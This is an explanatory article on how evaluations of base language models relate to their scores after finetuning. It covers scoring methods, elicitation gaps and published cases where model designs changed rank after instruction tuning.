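# Do evaluations before finetuning underestimate what language models can do?

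## What is measured before and after finetuning

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Developers train these models in stages. In the longest stage, pretraining, they run the network over trillions of tokens of web pages, papers and code and adjust its weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) to improve its predictions. The result is a base model. All later training is called post-training, and "finetuning" is an older, looser word for much the same thing. Post-training turns the base model into one that answers questions, follows instructions and, in recent systems, works through a problem at length before answering.

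Developers test their models both before and after finetuning. They test early because pretraining takes most of the computing. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), an account of an openly released model family, puts the base model's share at over 90%. A group choosing between two designs, or between two collections of training text, would much rather compare a few small base models than finish several large ones, so it matters how informative a base model's score is. But scores from before and after finetuning are hard to compare, because they come from different weights and, very often, from different kinds of test.

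### The stages of training

Pretraining teaches a model only to predict the next token, so a base model produces a plausible continuation of whatever text it is given. Given a question, it may continue with the answer or with more questions, as in an exam paper. *On Predicting the Post-training Potential of Pre-trained LLMs* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) calls this the generation gap: base models generally cannot follow an instruction or write a well-structured open-ended reply, so grading their replies is a poor way to judge how good they are.

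Instruction finetuning, also called supervised finetuning, continues a model's training on curated instructions paired with good responses. Afterwards, the model replies to a request instead of merely continuing the text. According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to the later stages of training, a model gets its knowledge from pretraining and the form of its responses from supervised finetuning.

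Preference training uses comparisons between answers. In the classic method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rank several answers to the same prompt, and trainers fit a second model to predict those rankings. A reinforcement learning algorithm then trains the language model to produce answers that the second model scores highly. Direct preference optimization (DPO) needs less compute because it trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a second model to score them. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) lists helpfulness, harmlessness, honesty and style among the qualities that developers try to change at this stage. *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, describes how preference training also lowered scores on some public language-processing tests, and how mixing pretraining updates back in reduced these drops but did not remove them all.

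In reinforcement learning with checkable rewards, the model makes many attempts at a problem, and a program checks each one by comparing the final number with the correct answer or running the code's tests. Training then raises the probability of the attempts that passed, so nobody has to supply a worked solution. According to *What Broke & Why*, this changes how the model decides when to search again, which path to take and when to stop.

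Developers do not always run all these stages or run them in the same order. For reasoning and agent work, they often skip preference training. Ettinger and colleagues took one version of Olmo 3 through all three later stages and trained another with reinforcement learning directly from the base model. The distinction between base model and post-training has also blurred. Ettinger and colleagues pretrained the Olmo 3 base models on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then gave them another 100 billion tokens of "midtraining", deliberately including instruction data and worked-out reasoning. They had kept such material out of the main pretraining run partly because it has an outsized effect on test results.

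Scores before and after finetuning can differ widely. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 base model scored 43.8, and the finished reasoning model, Olmo 3.1 Think, scored 96.2. On BigBench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, they scored 77.6 and 88.6. But the developers used different test suites for base and finished models, so these gaps do not measure the effect of training alone.

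### From a model to a score

In a zero-shot test, the model's prompt contains only the task. In a few-shot test, worked examples come first, commonly five of them. Qian, Samuel and colleagues (2026) explain in *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* that these examples matter so much for base models because they clarify a task that a short prompt can leave unclear. The examples show what sort of text should come next, which is roughly what instruction finetuning would otherwise have taught.

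Next the tester has to turn the model's output into a number, and there are two ways of doing it. One uses likelihood and never asks the model to write anything. Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *OLMES*, a proposed standard for such tests, illustrate it with a school science question about what Earth's core mainly consists of, with the options basalt, iron, magma and quartz. The testing software appends each option to the question and adds up the log-probabilities that the model gives to the option's tokens:

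ℓ(option) = Σ log P(token | question, earlier tokens of the option)

The option with the highest total counts as the model's answer. Every extra token lowers the total, which puts long options at a disadvantage, so testers usually correct for length, for instance by dividing by the number of characters. The prompt in this "cloze" version does not show the alternatives, so an option such as "none of the above" does not work. A lettered version lists the options as A, B, C and D, and the software compares only the probabilities of the letters. People take multiple-choice exams this way, but it requires the model to match an answer to its letter. Qian and colleagues found the cloze version more informative for small models and the lettered version increasingly competitive for larger ones.

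The other way is free generation. The model writes a reply, and a program extracts the answer or runs the code, or a judge grades the text. This is close to how people use a finished model, but it suits base models badly, for the reason Li and colleagues give. Likelihood scoring avoids the problem by limiting the model to the given options. As *In Case You Missed It* (2024) points out, it gives meaningful results even for checkpoints, the copies that developers save partway through pretraining. Some benchmarks therefore use both methods. *Global PIQA* (2025), a test of everyday reasoning in more than a hundred languages, scores base models by likelihood and instruction-tuned models by generation. Comparing a model before and after finetuning in this way changes both the weights and the scoring method.

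A multiple-choice score also means little without its chance level, the score that random guessing would get. Five of the ten benchmarks that Gu and colleagues cover have four options, which puts chance at 25%. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, has two options, and CommonsenseQA has five. A score of 50% is thus twice chance on a four-option test and worth nothing on BoolQ. One common correction maps chance to 0 and a perfect score to 1:

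rescaled score = (score − chance) / (1 − chance)

For the four-option test this gives (0.50 − 0.25) / 0.75, or about 0.33.

Scores at chance are common early on, and they are easy to misread. Accuracy counts an answer only when the right option overtakes all the others. If the probability of the right option climbs from 5% to 24% while a wrong one sits at 30%, the model has improved a good deal and its accuracy on that question is still zero. Developers of small models therefore often prefer a continuous measure. The oldest is perplexity, which says how badly a model predicts held-out text:

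perplexity = exp( −(1/N) Σ log P(token | earlier tokens) )

where N is the number of tokens. A model that gives probability 1/10 to each token that actually occurs has a perplexity of 10, as if it were guessing among ten equally likely candidates every time. Lower is better. For their small-scale experiments Ettinger and colleagues used a relative of perplexity, bits-per-byte, which divides the negative log-likelihood of the correct answer by the answer's length in bytes and so does not depend on how a given model cuts text into tokens.

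Even on a good benchmark, a model's score varies from checkpoint to checkpoint. *Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025) tracked billion-parameter models over the last 30 checkpoints of their training. Accuracy on ARC-Challenge, a set of harder school science questions, varied over a range of 1.7 percentage points. A one-point difference between two such models may therefore reflect only when their training was stopped.

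### Several attempts: pass@k

Where a program can check answers, testers often allow the model more than one try. The quantity pass@k is the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. One could draw k answers and look, but the result would jump about from run to run. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, drew a larger number n of samples for each problem, counted the c correct ones, and averaged the following over all problems:

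pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k things out of n. There are C(n−c, k) ways to pick k samples that are all failures, so the fraction is the share of possible picks without a single success. With n = 10, c = 2 and k = 5 there are 252 possible picks, 56 of them contain only failures, and pass@5 comes to 0.78. (If there are fewer than k failures, every pick contains a success and the estimate is 1.)

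A simpler formula, 1 − (1−p)^k, uses the observed success rate p = c/n and gives 0.67 in the example. Chen and colleagues showed that its estimates are too low on average for any k above 1. The curve flattens as p rises, so underestimating p lowers the result more than overestimating it by the same amount raises it. *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (2026) still treats the estimator with the binomial coefficients as standard for code.

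A model's score can depend heavily on how many tries it gets. Chen and colleagues tested Codex, a GPT model finetuned on public code, on 164 hand-written programming problems. It solved 28.8% of them with one sample per problem and 70.2% with a hundred.

### Comparing two rankings: Kendall's tau

To ask whether early tests put models in the right order, one needs a measure of agreement between rankings. Kendall's tau looks at every pair of models and checks whether both rankings place the same one ahead:

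tau = (agreeing pairs − disagreeing pairs) / all pairs

Kendall's tau runs from −1, for a reversed order, to 1, for an identical one. Suppose four models rank P, Q, R, S before finetuning and P, R, S, Q afterwards. Of the six pairs, four (PQ, PR, PS and RS) keep their order and two (QR and QS) reverse, so tau is (4 − 2)/6, or 0.33, even though only Q has moved relative to the others. The share of pairs that agree, which is often easier to picture, is (1 + tau)/2, or two thirds here. This formula for tau assumes no ties; *Don't Pass@k* (2025) gives a variant that adjusts for them.

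Even before finetuning, two evaluations can rank the same models very differently. Qian and colleagues scored six Norwegian models, each with two billion parameters and identical except for their pretraining data, under two defensible setups that differed in question format, metric and method of averaging over tasks. Kendall's tau between the two final rankings was −0.6, which, with no ties, means that they ordered twelve of the fifteen pairs of models differently. The training corpus that ranked first under one setup ranked last under the other, so a developer choosing a corpus would have drawn opposite conclusions about the same models.

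### Scores and capability

A score depends on both the model's weights and the evaluation procedure. Gu and colleagues collected published results on ARC-Challenge and found one that put Llama3-8B, a base model from Meta, at 60.2, using the cloze version with 25 worked examples. The same weights scored 79.3 under their own standard, which used the lettered version with five examples. The gap between models also varied by source. Llama2-13B was level with Llama3-8B on one public leaderboard and eleven points behind it in Meta's own figures.

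It would be odd to say that Llama3-8B had two different levels of ability in school science. The natural thing to say is that one procedure brought out more of it. Capability, in the sense needed here, is the best score that anyone can reach from given weights with a stated effort. If S(w, e) is the score of weights w under procedure e, and E is the set of procedures that the effort allows, then

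capability(w, E) = the maximum of S(w, e) over all e in E

Elicitation is the effort made to get a model to perform at its best. It can include trying many wordings, adding worked examples, drawing a hundred samples, supplying tools, or finetuning on a certain amount of data. The elicitation gap is the difference between a measured score and the best score the same weights give under better elicitation. The definition must limit how much effort is allowed, because enough further training could bring almost any weights to almost any score.

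When a model is given many samples per problem, its score depends on how one of them is chosen, so a description of the effort should include the selection method. Chen and colleagues trained a second version of Codex on self-contained functions, and it solved 37.7% of their problems with one sample. With a hundred samples per problem, it solved 44.5% when they picked the sample to which the model gave the highest average log-probability, and 77.5% when they picked one that passed the unit tests. The weights were the same in all three cases, but the last method works only for somebody who already has the tests.

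### Three claims about an early score

People who distrust early evaluations may have any of three complaints in mind, and evidence for one often does duty for another.

The level claim is that the early score is too low: the model can do better than the number suggests, by some amount worth knowing. The order claim is that early scores rank models as their scores after post-training will. Li and colleagues state it formally. A scoring function S, computed on base models alone, is reliable if, for any two base models i and j,

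S(i) > S(j) implies later score(i) > later score(j)

S can meet this condition without resembling the later score or even being in the same units. For example, negative perplexity would meet the condition if it gave the right ranking. The bound claim is that the true capability is at least as high as the early score, however large the gap between them.

Scores that are thirty points too low can still help someone choose between two pretraining corpora, as long as they rank the resulting models correctly. But a ranking doesn't help someone decide whether a single model has passed a danger threshold, which requires knowing the model's actual level of capability, or at least a bound on it.

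In a hypothetical example, model A scores 50 before finetuning and 55 after, while model B scores 40 before and 70 after. If the later scores are the most anyone can get from the finetuned models, the early scores are valid lower bounds, but they underestimate A by 5 points and B by 30. Anyone who chose A based on the early scores would have ended up with the weaker model after finetuning. The table varies the later scores and keeps the early ones fixed.

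| A: before → after | B: before → after | Early scores too low? | Order right? | Lower bound on the finished model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 → 55 | 40 → 70 | yes | no | yes |
| 50 → 80 | 40 → 70 | yes | yes | yes |
| 50 → 50 | 40 → 40 | no | yes | yes |
| 50 → 45 | 40 → 35 | no, too high | yes | no |

Either the order or the bound can hold without the other. If a particular model's early score is too low, it is a lower bound for that model. But if early scores are too low on average, they may not be lower bounds for every model, because some models may still have got worse. A bound must also specify which weights it applies to. In the last row, 50 is a lower bound for A's base weights, since anyone who still has a copy can get 50 again, but not for the finetuned A, which scores 45.

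If A starts ahead, the order reverses exactly when B's gain exceeds A's by more than A's early lead. In the first row, the gains differ by 25 points, more than the lead of 10. Early rankings are therefore more reliable when the differences between gains are small compared with the early differences in score, whatever the average gain. *What Language Model Architecture and Pretraining Objective Work Best for Zero-Shot Generalization?* (Wang, Roberts and colleagues, 2022) compared model designs before and after instruction finetuning and found gains unequal enough to reverse their order.

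## Model designs that changed places after finetuning

Wang and colleagues belonged to BigScience, an open research collaboration that was preparing to train a language model with 176 billion parameters (weights). They compared six smaller models to find the best design for it, and the best choice depended on whether instruction finetuning would follow.

### Three architectures and two kinds of exercise

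All six models were transformers, which use a mechanism called attention to add information from other tokens to each token's internal representation. The three architectures differ in which other tokens each token can use information from. In a causal decoder, the design behind the GPT series, a token can use information only from the tokens before it, even inside the prompt. In a non-causal decoder, this restriction applies only to the answer, and prompt tokens can also use information from later tokens in the prompt. An encoder-decoder has two stacks of layers. The encoder processes the prompt in both directions, and the decoder uses the encoder's output to produce the answer one token at a time.

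The pretraining objective is the task the model trains on. Full language modelling is ordinary next-token prediction. Prefix language modelling splits each passage at a random point, gives the model the first part and scores only its predictions of the second. Masked language modelling removes short spans from a passage, about three tokens each and 15% of the text in total, and trains the model to fill them in. For example, the input might be "Earth's core ____ iron and nickel" and the target "consists mainly of". Wang and colleagues trained six models by pairing the causal decoder with the full and masked objectives, and each of the other two architectures with the prefix and masked objectives.

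Each model processed 168 billion tokens of C4, a collection of web text, but the amount of feedback it received depended on its training objective. Models were scored on predicting every token in full language modelling, about half of them in prefix language modelling, and about 18%, or some 30 billion, in masking. Wang and colleagues accepted this difference to keep computation constant. For the same reason, they gave the encoder-decoder 11 billion parameters and the decoders 4.8 billion. Each token passes through only one of the encoder-decoder's two stacks, so doubling the parameters leaves the computation roughly unchanged.

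Wang and colleagues then finetuned the models on another 13 billion tokens, using the data of many prompted tasks on which other researchers had finetuned T0, an earlier encoder-decoder. They tested the finetuned models zero-shot on two suites. EAI-Eval averages accuracy over 31 datasets with one prompt each, and chance is about 33%. T0-Eval takes the median over many prompts for each of 11 datasets, and chance is 41.7%.

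### The two rankings

Before finetuning, the causal decoder scored highest, with 44.2 on EAI-Eval and 42.4 on T0-Eval. The non-causal decoder scored 43.5 and 41.8, and the encoder-decoder with prefix language modelling scored 39.9 and 41.7. After finetuning, the causal decoder reached 50.4 and 51.4, but an encoder-decoder pretrained with masking reached 51.3 and 60.6. Choosing the causal decoder for its early scores would therefore have led to a T0-Eval score about nine points lower after finetuning.

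The ranking before finetuning at 168 billion tokens leaves out the masked models because Wang and colleagues had tested them halfway through pretraining, found them close to chance, and judged them unsuitable for zero-shot testing without finetuning. All six models have scores from before and after finetuning at that halfway point (84 billion tokens), so one can compare two complete rankings there.

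| Base model | EAI-Eval before (84B) | EAI-Eval after (84B) | T0-Eval after (84B) | EAI-Eval after (168B) | T0-Eval after (168B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal decoder, full | 42.4 | 49.0 | 49.9 | 50.4 | 51.4 |
| Non-causal decoder, prefix | 42.2 | 46.3 | 50.0 | 48.9 | 54.0 |
| Encoder-decoder, prefix | 39.6 | 43.2 | 46.5 | 44.2 | 45.8 |
| Causal decoder, masked | 37.8 | 45.8 | 48.2 | 47.1 | 50.3 |
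| Non-causal decoder, masked | 37.7 | 49.0 | 52.6 | 51.0 | 55.2 |
| Encoder-decoder, masked | 34.6 | 49.0 | 56.5 | 51.3 | 60.6 |

Six models form fifteen pairs. Compare the first column of scores with T0-Eval after finetuning at the same point. Only four pairs keep their order: the causal decoder with full language modelling and the non-causal decoder with the prefix objective both stay ahead of the prefix encoder-decoder and of the masked causal decoder. The other eleven reverse, so

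tau = (4 − 11) / 15 = −7/15, or about −0.47

With EAI-Eval as the later test, five pairs keep their order, seven reverse, and three tie because three models finish on exactly 49.0. Counting ties as neither agreement nor disagreement,

tau = (5 − 7) / 15 = −2/15, or about −0.13

In one of those ties, the causal decoder with full language modelling led the masked encoder-decoder by 7.8 points before finetuning. It then gained 6.6 points on EAI-Eval while the encoder-decoder gained 14.4. The difference between those gains equalled the original lead, so the two finished level, and any larger gain by the encoder-decoder would have put it ahead.

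Neither value of tau is strong statistical evidence. A random ordering of six models would give a tau of −7/15 or lower about one time in seven. The result deserves attention because some of the gaps are large, and each of those needs to be checked separately.

### How far the reversal holds up

Most of the changes in rank after finetuning came from the masked models. The three models in the main early ranking kept their order on EAI-Eval (50.4, 48.9 and 44.2), and only the two decoders swapped places on T0-Eval, so tau for those three is 1 on the first suite and 1/3 on the second. The third model, an encoder-decoder pretrained with the prefix objective, was last before finetuning and last of all six models afterwards. The model that came first after finetuning was a different encoder-decoder with a different pretraining objective.

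The early scores of the masked models were 37.8, 37.7 and 34.6, against a chance level of about 33. These models had been trained to fill gaps, but the test required them to judge how a text continues. A side experiment by Wang and colleagues suggests how much this mismatch matters. They took masked models after 38 billion tokens and trained them on 4 billion tokens of language modelling. The encoder-decoder then scored 38.6 on EAI-Eval, four points more than the purely masked version scored after 84 billion tokens. On this test, the 4 billion tokens of language modelling helped more than another 46 billion tokens of masking. The encoder-decoder's early score of 34.6 was therefore a poor measure of what it had learned, and its last place was not a sound basis for judging the design.

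Another comparison in the paper avoids this difficulty. T5, an older encoder-decoder, was pretrained on 1.28 trillion tokens with a masked objective and then on 131 billion tokens of language modelling, so it had plenty of practice at continuing text. It still scored only 39.0 on EAI-Eval, five points below the causal decoder. T0, the instruction-finetuned version of T5, scored 52.2 and 62.5 on the two suites, higher on both than the causal decoder after finetuning. Because T5 had far more pretraining than the causal decoder, T0's higher scores are little evidence about architecture. But the extra pretraining also makes T5's low early score harder to attribute to a lack of training, and in this case an encoder-decoder with some preparation for the early test did move from behind to ahead after finetuning.

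Every base model ranked at 168 billion tokens scored between 41.7 and 42.4 on T0-Eval, where guessing earns 41.7, so there was no meaningful early order for finetuning to reverse. The large negative tau therefore compares early scores on one suite with later scores on another. EAI-Eval allows a like-for-like comparison, but the masked encoder-decoder finished only 0.9 points ahead of the causal decoder there. A gap that small could easily be noise. The prefix encoder-decoder's finetuned score on T0-Eval fell by 0.7 points when its pretraining doubled, and the extra pretraining is unlikely to have harmed it. On EAI-Eval, finetuning erased the causal decoder's clear lead but did not clearly put the masked encoder-decoder ahead.

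The 9.2-point lead on T0-Eval is much harder to dismiss. With half its pretraining, the masked encoder-decoder had already passed the final score of every other design. (A caption in the paper says a quarter, but the accompanying scores give it 53.7 at that stage, still short of the 55.2 that the masked non-causal decoder eventually reached.)

The two suites also favour different models. EAI-Eval's prompts follow those that OpenAI's researchers tuned by hand for GPT-3, a causal decoder, and phrase tasks as text to continue. Volunteers wrote T0-Eval's prompts to be natural and varied, without regard to any model's score. Causal decoders did especially well on the EAI-Eval tasks that T0-Eval lacks. Much of the difference came from LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage, a task close to the causal decoder's pretraining.

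Finally, the winning encoder-decoder had more than twice as many parameters as the causal decoder. The masked non-causal decoder controls for size because it also has 4.8 billion parameters. Halfway through pretraining, it trailed the causal decoder by 37.7 to 42.4. After full pretraining and finetuning, it led by 51.0 to 50.4 on EAI-Eval and by 55.2 to 51.4 on T0-Eval. So a reversal of 3.8 points remains on T0-Eval even at equal size. The encoder-decoder's further 5.4 points over this control could come from its separate encoder or its extra parameters, because these experiments don't separate the two effects.

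### Separating the objective from the architecture

The finetuned scores at 168 billion tokens roughly separate the effect of architecture from that of pretraining objective. For the encoder-decoder, using masking instead of prefix language modelling raised the score by 7.1 points on EAI-Eval and 14.8 on T0-Eval. The same change raised the non-causal decoder's scores by 2.1 and 1.2 points. For the causal decoder, using masking instead of full language modelling lowered the scores by 3.3 and 1.1 points.

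The effect of changing the architecture depended on the training objective. Under language modelling, moving from a causal decoder to an encoder-decoder lowered scores by 6.2 points on EAI-Eval and 5.6 on T0-Eval. Under masking, the same change raised them by 4.2 and 10.3 points. So neither masking nor the encoder-decoder architecture is better in general after finetuning. The benefit comes from combining them, plausibly because learning to fill gaps favours representations that use the text on both sides of each gap, which a causal decoder cannot build.

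Scores from before finetuning ranked the architectures fairly well when all the models had trained on language modelling, but badly when the models had trained on different objectives. A cleaner test of objectives would need models that match in everything else. *Seq vs Seq* (2025) provides pairs of encoder-only and decoder-only models that share data and training recipe. But encoder-only models fall outside the comparison here because, as Wang and colleagues point out, they can return only as many tokens as they receive, which rules out most zero-shot uses.

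### Switching the objective late

Wang and colleagues did not recommend giving up causal decoders, because a masked encoder-decoder may be a poor fit for open-ended writing. They instead proposed changing the training objective late in pretraining. A developer pretrains a causal decoder with full language modelling and keeps a copy for writing. The developer then converts another copy into a non-causal decoder, trains it further with masking, and finetunes it on instructions. The conversion is simple because it keeps the same weights and changes only which tokens each token can attend to.

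After switching from full language modelling to masking, a model needed 51 billion additional tokens to match the validation loss (the prediction error on held-out text) of a non-causal masked decoder trained from scratch on 168 billion. A developer can therefore get both models for 1.3 times the compute of training one. The opposite switch, from masking to full language modelling, needed 105 billion tokens. Converting an encoder-decoder into a causal decoder worked worse than training one from scratch.

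To check whether the masking helped, rather than the extra training, Wang and colleagues gave a causal decoder the same additional 51 billion tokens of ordinary language modelling. After instruction finetuning, it scored 51.3 on EAI-Eval and 52.1 on T0-Eval, while the late-masking model scored 52.3 and 54.9. They describe the late-masking model as the best by a significant margin. But a third variant, with ordinary language modelling throughout and two-way attention only during finetuning, scored 52.3 on EAI-Eval and 52.0 on T0-Eval, so late masking itself helped only on T0-Eval. Even there, the late-masking model scored 5.7 points below the masked encoder-decoder.

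### Encoder-decoders with a newer recipe

Most developers settled on causal decoders anyway, and for three years there was little reason to revisit the question. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues at Google DeepMind revisited it in *Encoder-Decoder or Decoder-Only?* (2025), comparing five sizes of each design, from about 150 million to 8 billion parameters. They matched the two designs by number of parameters and used no masking. They trained the encoder-decoders with the prefix objective and the causal decoders with full language modelling, both on 1.6 trillion tokens, then instruction-finetuned the models on FLAN, a collection of more than 1,800 tasks. The scores below are averages across 13 tests, without worked examples.

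| Zero-shot average | 150M | 1B | 2B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder-decoder, before | 18.1 | 18.8 | 19.4 | 19.4 | 20.0 |
| Causal decoder, before | 21.1 | 24.4 | 26.3 | 28.1 | 31.1 |
| Encoder-decoder, after | 31.2 | 48.6 | 50.2 | 55.6 | 59.7 |
| Causal decoder, after | 30.0 | 43.7 | 53.8 | 54.6 | 58.3 |
| Causal decoder with two-way attention, after | 33.7 | 50.1 | 56.2 | 58.1 | 63.0 |

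Before finetuning, the causal decoder led at every size, and its lead grew from 3 points to 11. A developer who extrapolated from small trials would have become more confident in the causal decoder with each larger model. After finetuning, the encoder-decoder led by 1 to 5 points at four of the five sizes and trailed by almost 4 at the other. When the prompt included worked examples, the causal decoder led 43.4 to 35.1 at 8 billion parameters before finetuning, and the encoder-decoder led 61.3 to 59.0 afterward, although the finetuned results across all sizes were split three to two. It is fair to call the finetuned models "comparable", but they differed greatly on particular tests. The encoder-decoder was much better on ANLI, which asks whether one statement follows from another, and the causal decoder was much better on the ARC science questions.

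Zhang and colleagues note that Wang and colleagues observed similar results, but the results are less similar than they seem. The encoder-decoder that won in 2022 was trained with masking, and the one trained with the prefix objective, the counterpart of the model here, finished last. The 2025 models had about ten times as much pretraining text, newer components and a much broader set of finetuning tasks. Any of these differences might explain why an encoder-decoder with the prefix objective caught up in 2025 after staying behind in 2022.

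Perplexity before finetuning did not predict the later ranking either. In the 2025 experiments, the encoder-decoder with 8 billion parameters had about the same perplexity on held-out text as the causal decoder with 4 billion. Before finetuning, the encoder-decoder scored far lower on the zero-shot tests, 20.0 against 28.1, but after finetuning it scored higher, 59.7 against 54.6.

Zhang and colleagues conjecture that the causal decoder's early advantage comes mostly from its pretraining task matching the tests, not from greater capability. They add that their zero-shot prompts may have suited the encoder-decoder poorly. Worked examples should have closed most of the gap if unfamiliar prompts were its only cause, but at 8 billion parameters they raised the encoder-decoder by 15 points and the causal decoder by 12, which left a gap of 8. Part of that gap may be ability that the examples failed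 to bring out (an elicitation gap), and part may arise because the encoder-decoder learns more from the same finetuning (plasticity).

The reversal mostly disappeared when Zhang and colleagues finetuned the causal decoders with two-way attention over the prompt, which encoder-decoders have from the start. As the last row of the table shows, the modified decoders beat the encoder-decoders at every size zero-shot, and at four of five sizes with worked examples. The early ranking of the base models therefore matched the final order, provided that the developer made this one change during finetuning. Wang and colleagues had tried the same change in 2022 and found no meaningful effect, so it does not reliably help. The encoder-decoder also needs only about half the computing at equal parameters, and Zhang and colleagues still put it ahead on quality for a given amount of computing.

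Encoder-decoders don't always do badly before finetuning. In a related Google project, *Encoder-Decoder Gemma*, Zhang, Moiseev and colleagues (2025) took trained causal decoders from the Gemma 2 family, copied their weights into both halves of an encoder-decoder, and continued pretraining on up to 2 trillion tokens. Before finetuning, the version that pairs a 2-billion-parameter encoder with a 2-billion-parameter decoder averaged 49.7, against 47.9 for the original 2-billion-parameter decoder. After instruction finetuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback, the averages were 46.1 and 39.0. The averages fall because the later suite contains different tests, so scores can be compared only within each suite. At 9 billion parameters, the encoder-decoder led by 1.4 points before finetuning and 4.9 points after.

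Before finetuning, the adapted encoder-decoders trailed at three of four smaller sizes, by 0.2 to 0.7 points. After finetuning, they led at all four, by 3.1 to 7.2 points. The three changes count as reversals under the definition, but they are better described as near-ties that became clear leads. The adapted models also had twice the parameters and additional pretraining, so their later lead does not reflect the architecture alone.

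The same project gives some reason to doubt that masking helps in general. Zhang, Moiseev and colleagues compared the prefix objective with UL2, a mixture of gap-filling tasks of varying difficulty. At 2 billion parameters, UL2 scored slightly higher before finetuning (50.1 to 49.7) but clearly lower after supervised instruction finetuning (42.4 to 46.4). The order reversed in the same way at 9 billion. This goes against the 2022 pattern, in which models trained on gap-filling did better after finetuning. But the comparison was uneven, because the prefix models also learned from a teacher model's probabilities for each token, while the UL2 models learned only from the text.

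### Sparse and dense models

Developers also choose between dense and sparse models. A dense model uses all its parameters for every token. A sparse model, or mixture of experts, replaces some layers with many parallel subnetworks called experts, and a small router picks one or two of them for each token. This adds parameters with almost no extra computation per token, but they must all still fit in memory.

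In *Mixture-of-Experts Meets Instruction Tuning*, Zhou, Du and colleagues (2023) compared sparse models with dense T5 models that used the same amount of computing per token. They averaged results over four groups of tests before and after instruction finetuning on 1,836 tasks. At the largest matched size, the dense model scored 27.7 and the sparse model 17.8 before finetuning, but afterwards the dense model scored 51.7 and the sparse model 54.2. The order reversed in all twelve matched pairs, which covered five levels of computing. The dense models led by 6 to 10 points before finetuning, and the sparse models led by 0.7 to 6.5 points afterwards.

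The early scores make the twelve-out-of-twelve result less decisive than it looks. On BigBench Hard, the sparse base models scored between 0.0 and 0.2 when they had to answer directly, while the dense T5 models scored 27 to 30. Zhou and colleagues counted only exact matches, and such uniformly low scores suggest that the sparse models replied in the wrong form more than that they could not reason at all. A 27-point deficit on one of the four groups in a plain average lowers that average by almost seven points, which is most of the dense models' early lead. On MMLU, a set of four-option exam questions in 57 subjects, both dense and sparse models scored close to 25%, the chance level. The early order was therefore largely a product of floor effects, and finetuning replaced it with a meaningful one.

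Zhou and colleagues' largest sparse model gained far more from instruction finetuning than PaLM, a dense causal decoder from Google with 62 billion parameters. As base models, PaLM averaged 51.0 and the sparse model 18.4. After finetuning, PaLM rose 6.6 points to 57.6, and the sparse model rose 45.2 points to 63.6. The sparse model used about a third as much computing per token. In the paper's table, it scored higher than PaLM on three of the four groups of tests but much lower on question answering, at 63.9 to 85.3, although the text says it scored higher on all four. The two models also differed in architecture and pretraining, so the comparison is not a controlled test of sparsity.

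The ranking of sparse and dense models depended on how they were finetuned. When Zhou and colleagues finetuned each base model only on a single task, sparse models did worse overall than dense ones that used the same amount of computing. They attribute this to overfitting, since a sparse model has many more parameters and can learn the examples in a small dataset too closely. When they finetuned the models on instructions before the single task, the sparse models did better than the dense ones. A ranking of the same two base models before finetuning could therefore be right for one later use and wrong for another. The instructions were only in English, however, and after finetuning on them even the largest sparse model solved only 15.5% of a multilingual set of mathematics problems, compared with 18.2% for PaLM without any finetuning.

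More recent work suggests that sparse models' weakness in single-task finetuning was not inherent. *Multi-level context Modeling for consistent expert selection in Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) introduced a new routing method and reported that, after separate finetuning on each of six small language tasks, a sparse model using the method beat a dense model on almost all of them. The sparse model had also beaten a dense model at predicting text in pretraining, so the order did not change. These results call for some caution because the models were small and the researchers were testing their own method.

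At a larger scale, *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) examined Qwen3-30B-A3B, a sparse model with 30 billion parameters that uses 3.3 billion of them per token. After supervised finetuning, its loss on held-out examples matched that of a dense model with about 8.5 billion parameters. It would therefore beat a dense model that uses the same compute per token but lose to one of the same total size, so even after finetuning, the ranking depends on which of the two is matched. The best learning rates for dense models also worked nearly as well for the sparse one, so a sparse model does not necessarily need its own finetuning recipe.

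Sparse models seem to be harder to train with reinforcement learning. *What Broke & Why* compares the same Qwen model with a dense 14-billion-parameter model, and reports that the sparse model can reach higher performance but is more likely to become unstable, because its router can collapse. The guide also warns that the standard form of GRPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, breaks on sparse models. Which design performs better after training may therefore depend on whether the developers can keep training stable, which a test of the base model does not measure.

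## Abilities that a base model has but does not show

Many of the low early scores in those comparisons of designs were close to chance or to zero. A model can score that low because it lacks the ability or because the test fails to bring it out. The elicitation gap measures how much the test misses. It is the difference between the measured score and the best score the model could get within a given limit on effort. The gap cannot be negative as long as the tester's own procedure falls within that limit. Any published figure for the gap is a minimum, because someone might still find a better procedure.

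### Where the marks go

The most basic failure is that the model continues the question instead of answering it. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured how often this happens. They gave six open base models 500 questions from the MATH training set with no surrounding text, and had GPT-4o-mini judge whether each response attempted an answer or just continued the text. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models attempted an answer every time. DeepSeek-V3-Base, the largest of the six at 685 billion parameters, attempted one least often.

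A base model that does answer a problem may then keep writing. If it invents another problem and solves that too, software that takes the last number in the text as the answer will mark the wrong one. *BOSE* (Luan, Tian and colleagues, 2025), Ant Group's method for testing base models, handles this by starting every worked example in the prompt with "Problem:" and stopping the model as soon as it writes that word again.

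On a lettered multiple-choice test, a small model may give "Beijing" a high probability as the capital of China and still have no clear preference between "A" and "B". Luan and colleagues looked for this in checkpoints of two models they had pretrained. They computed Kendall's tau between the number of training steps and the test score, which should be near 1 if the model learns steadily and the test measures that learning. For the 1-billion-parameter model on MMLU, tau was 0.64 with lettered options and 0.85 with the cloze version, which scores the text of each answer instead of its letter. On MMLU-Pro, a harder successor, tau rose from 0.38 to 0.78. But for the 2-billion-parameter model on a Chinese counterpart of MMLU, it fell slightly, from 0.94 to 0.89.

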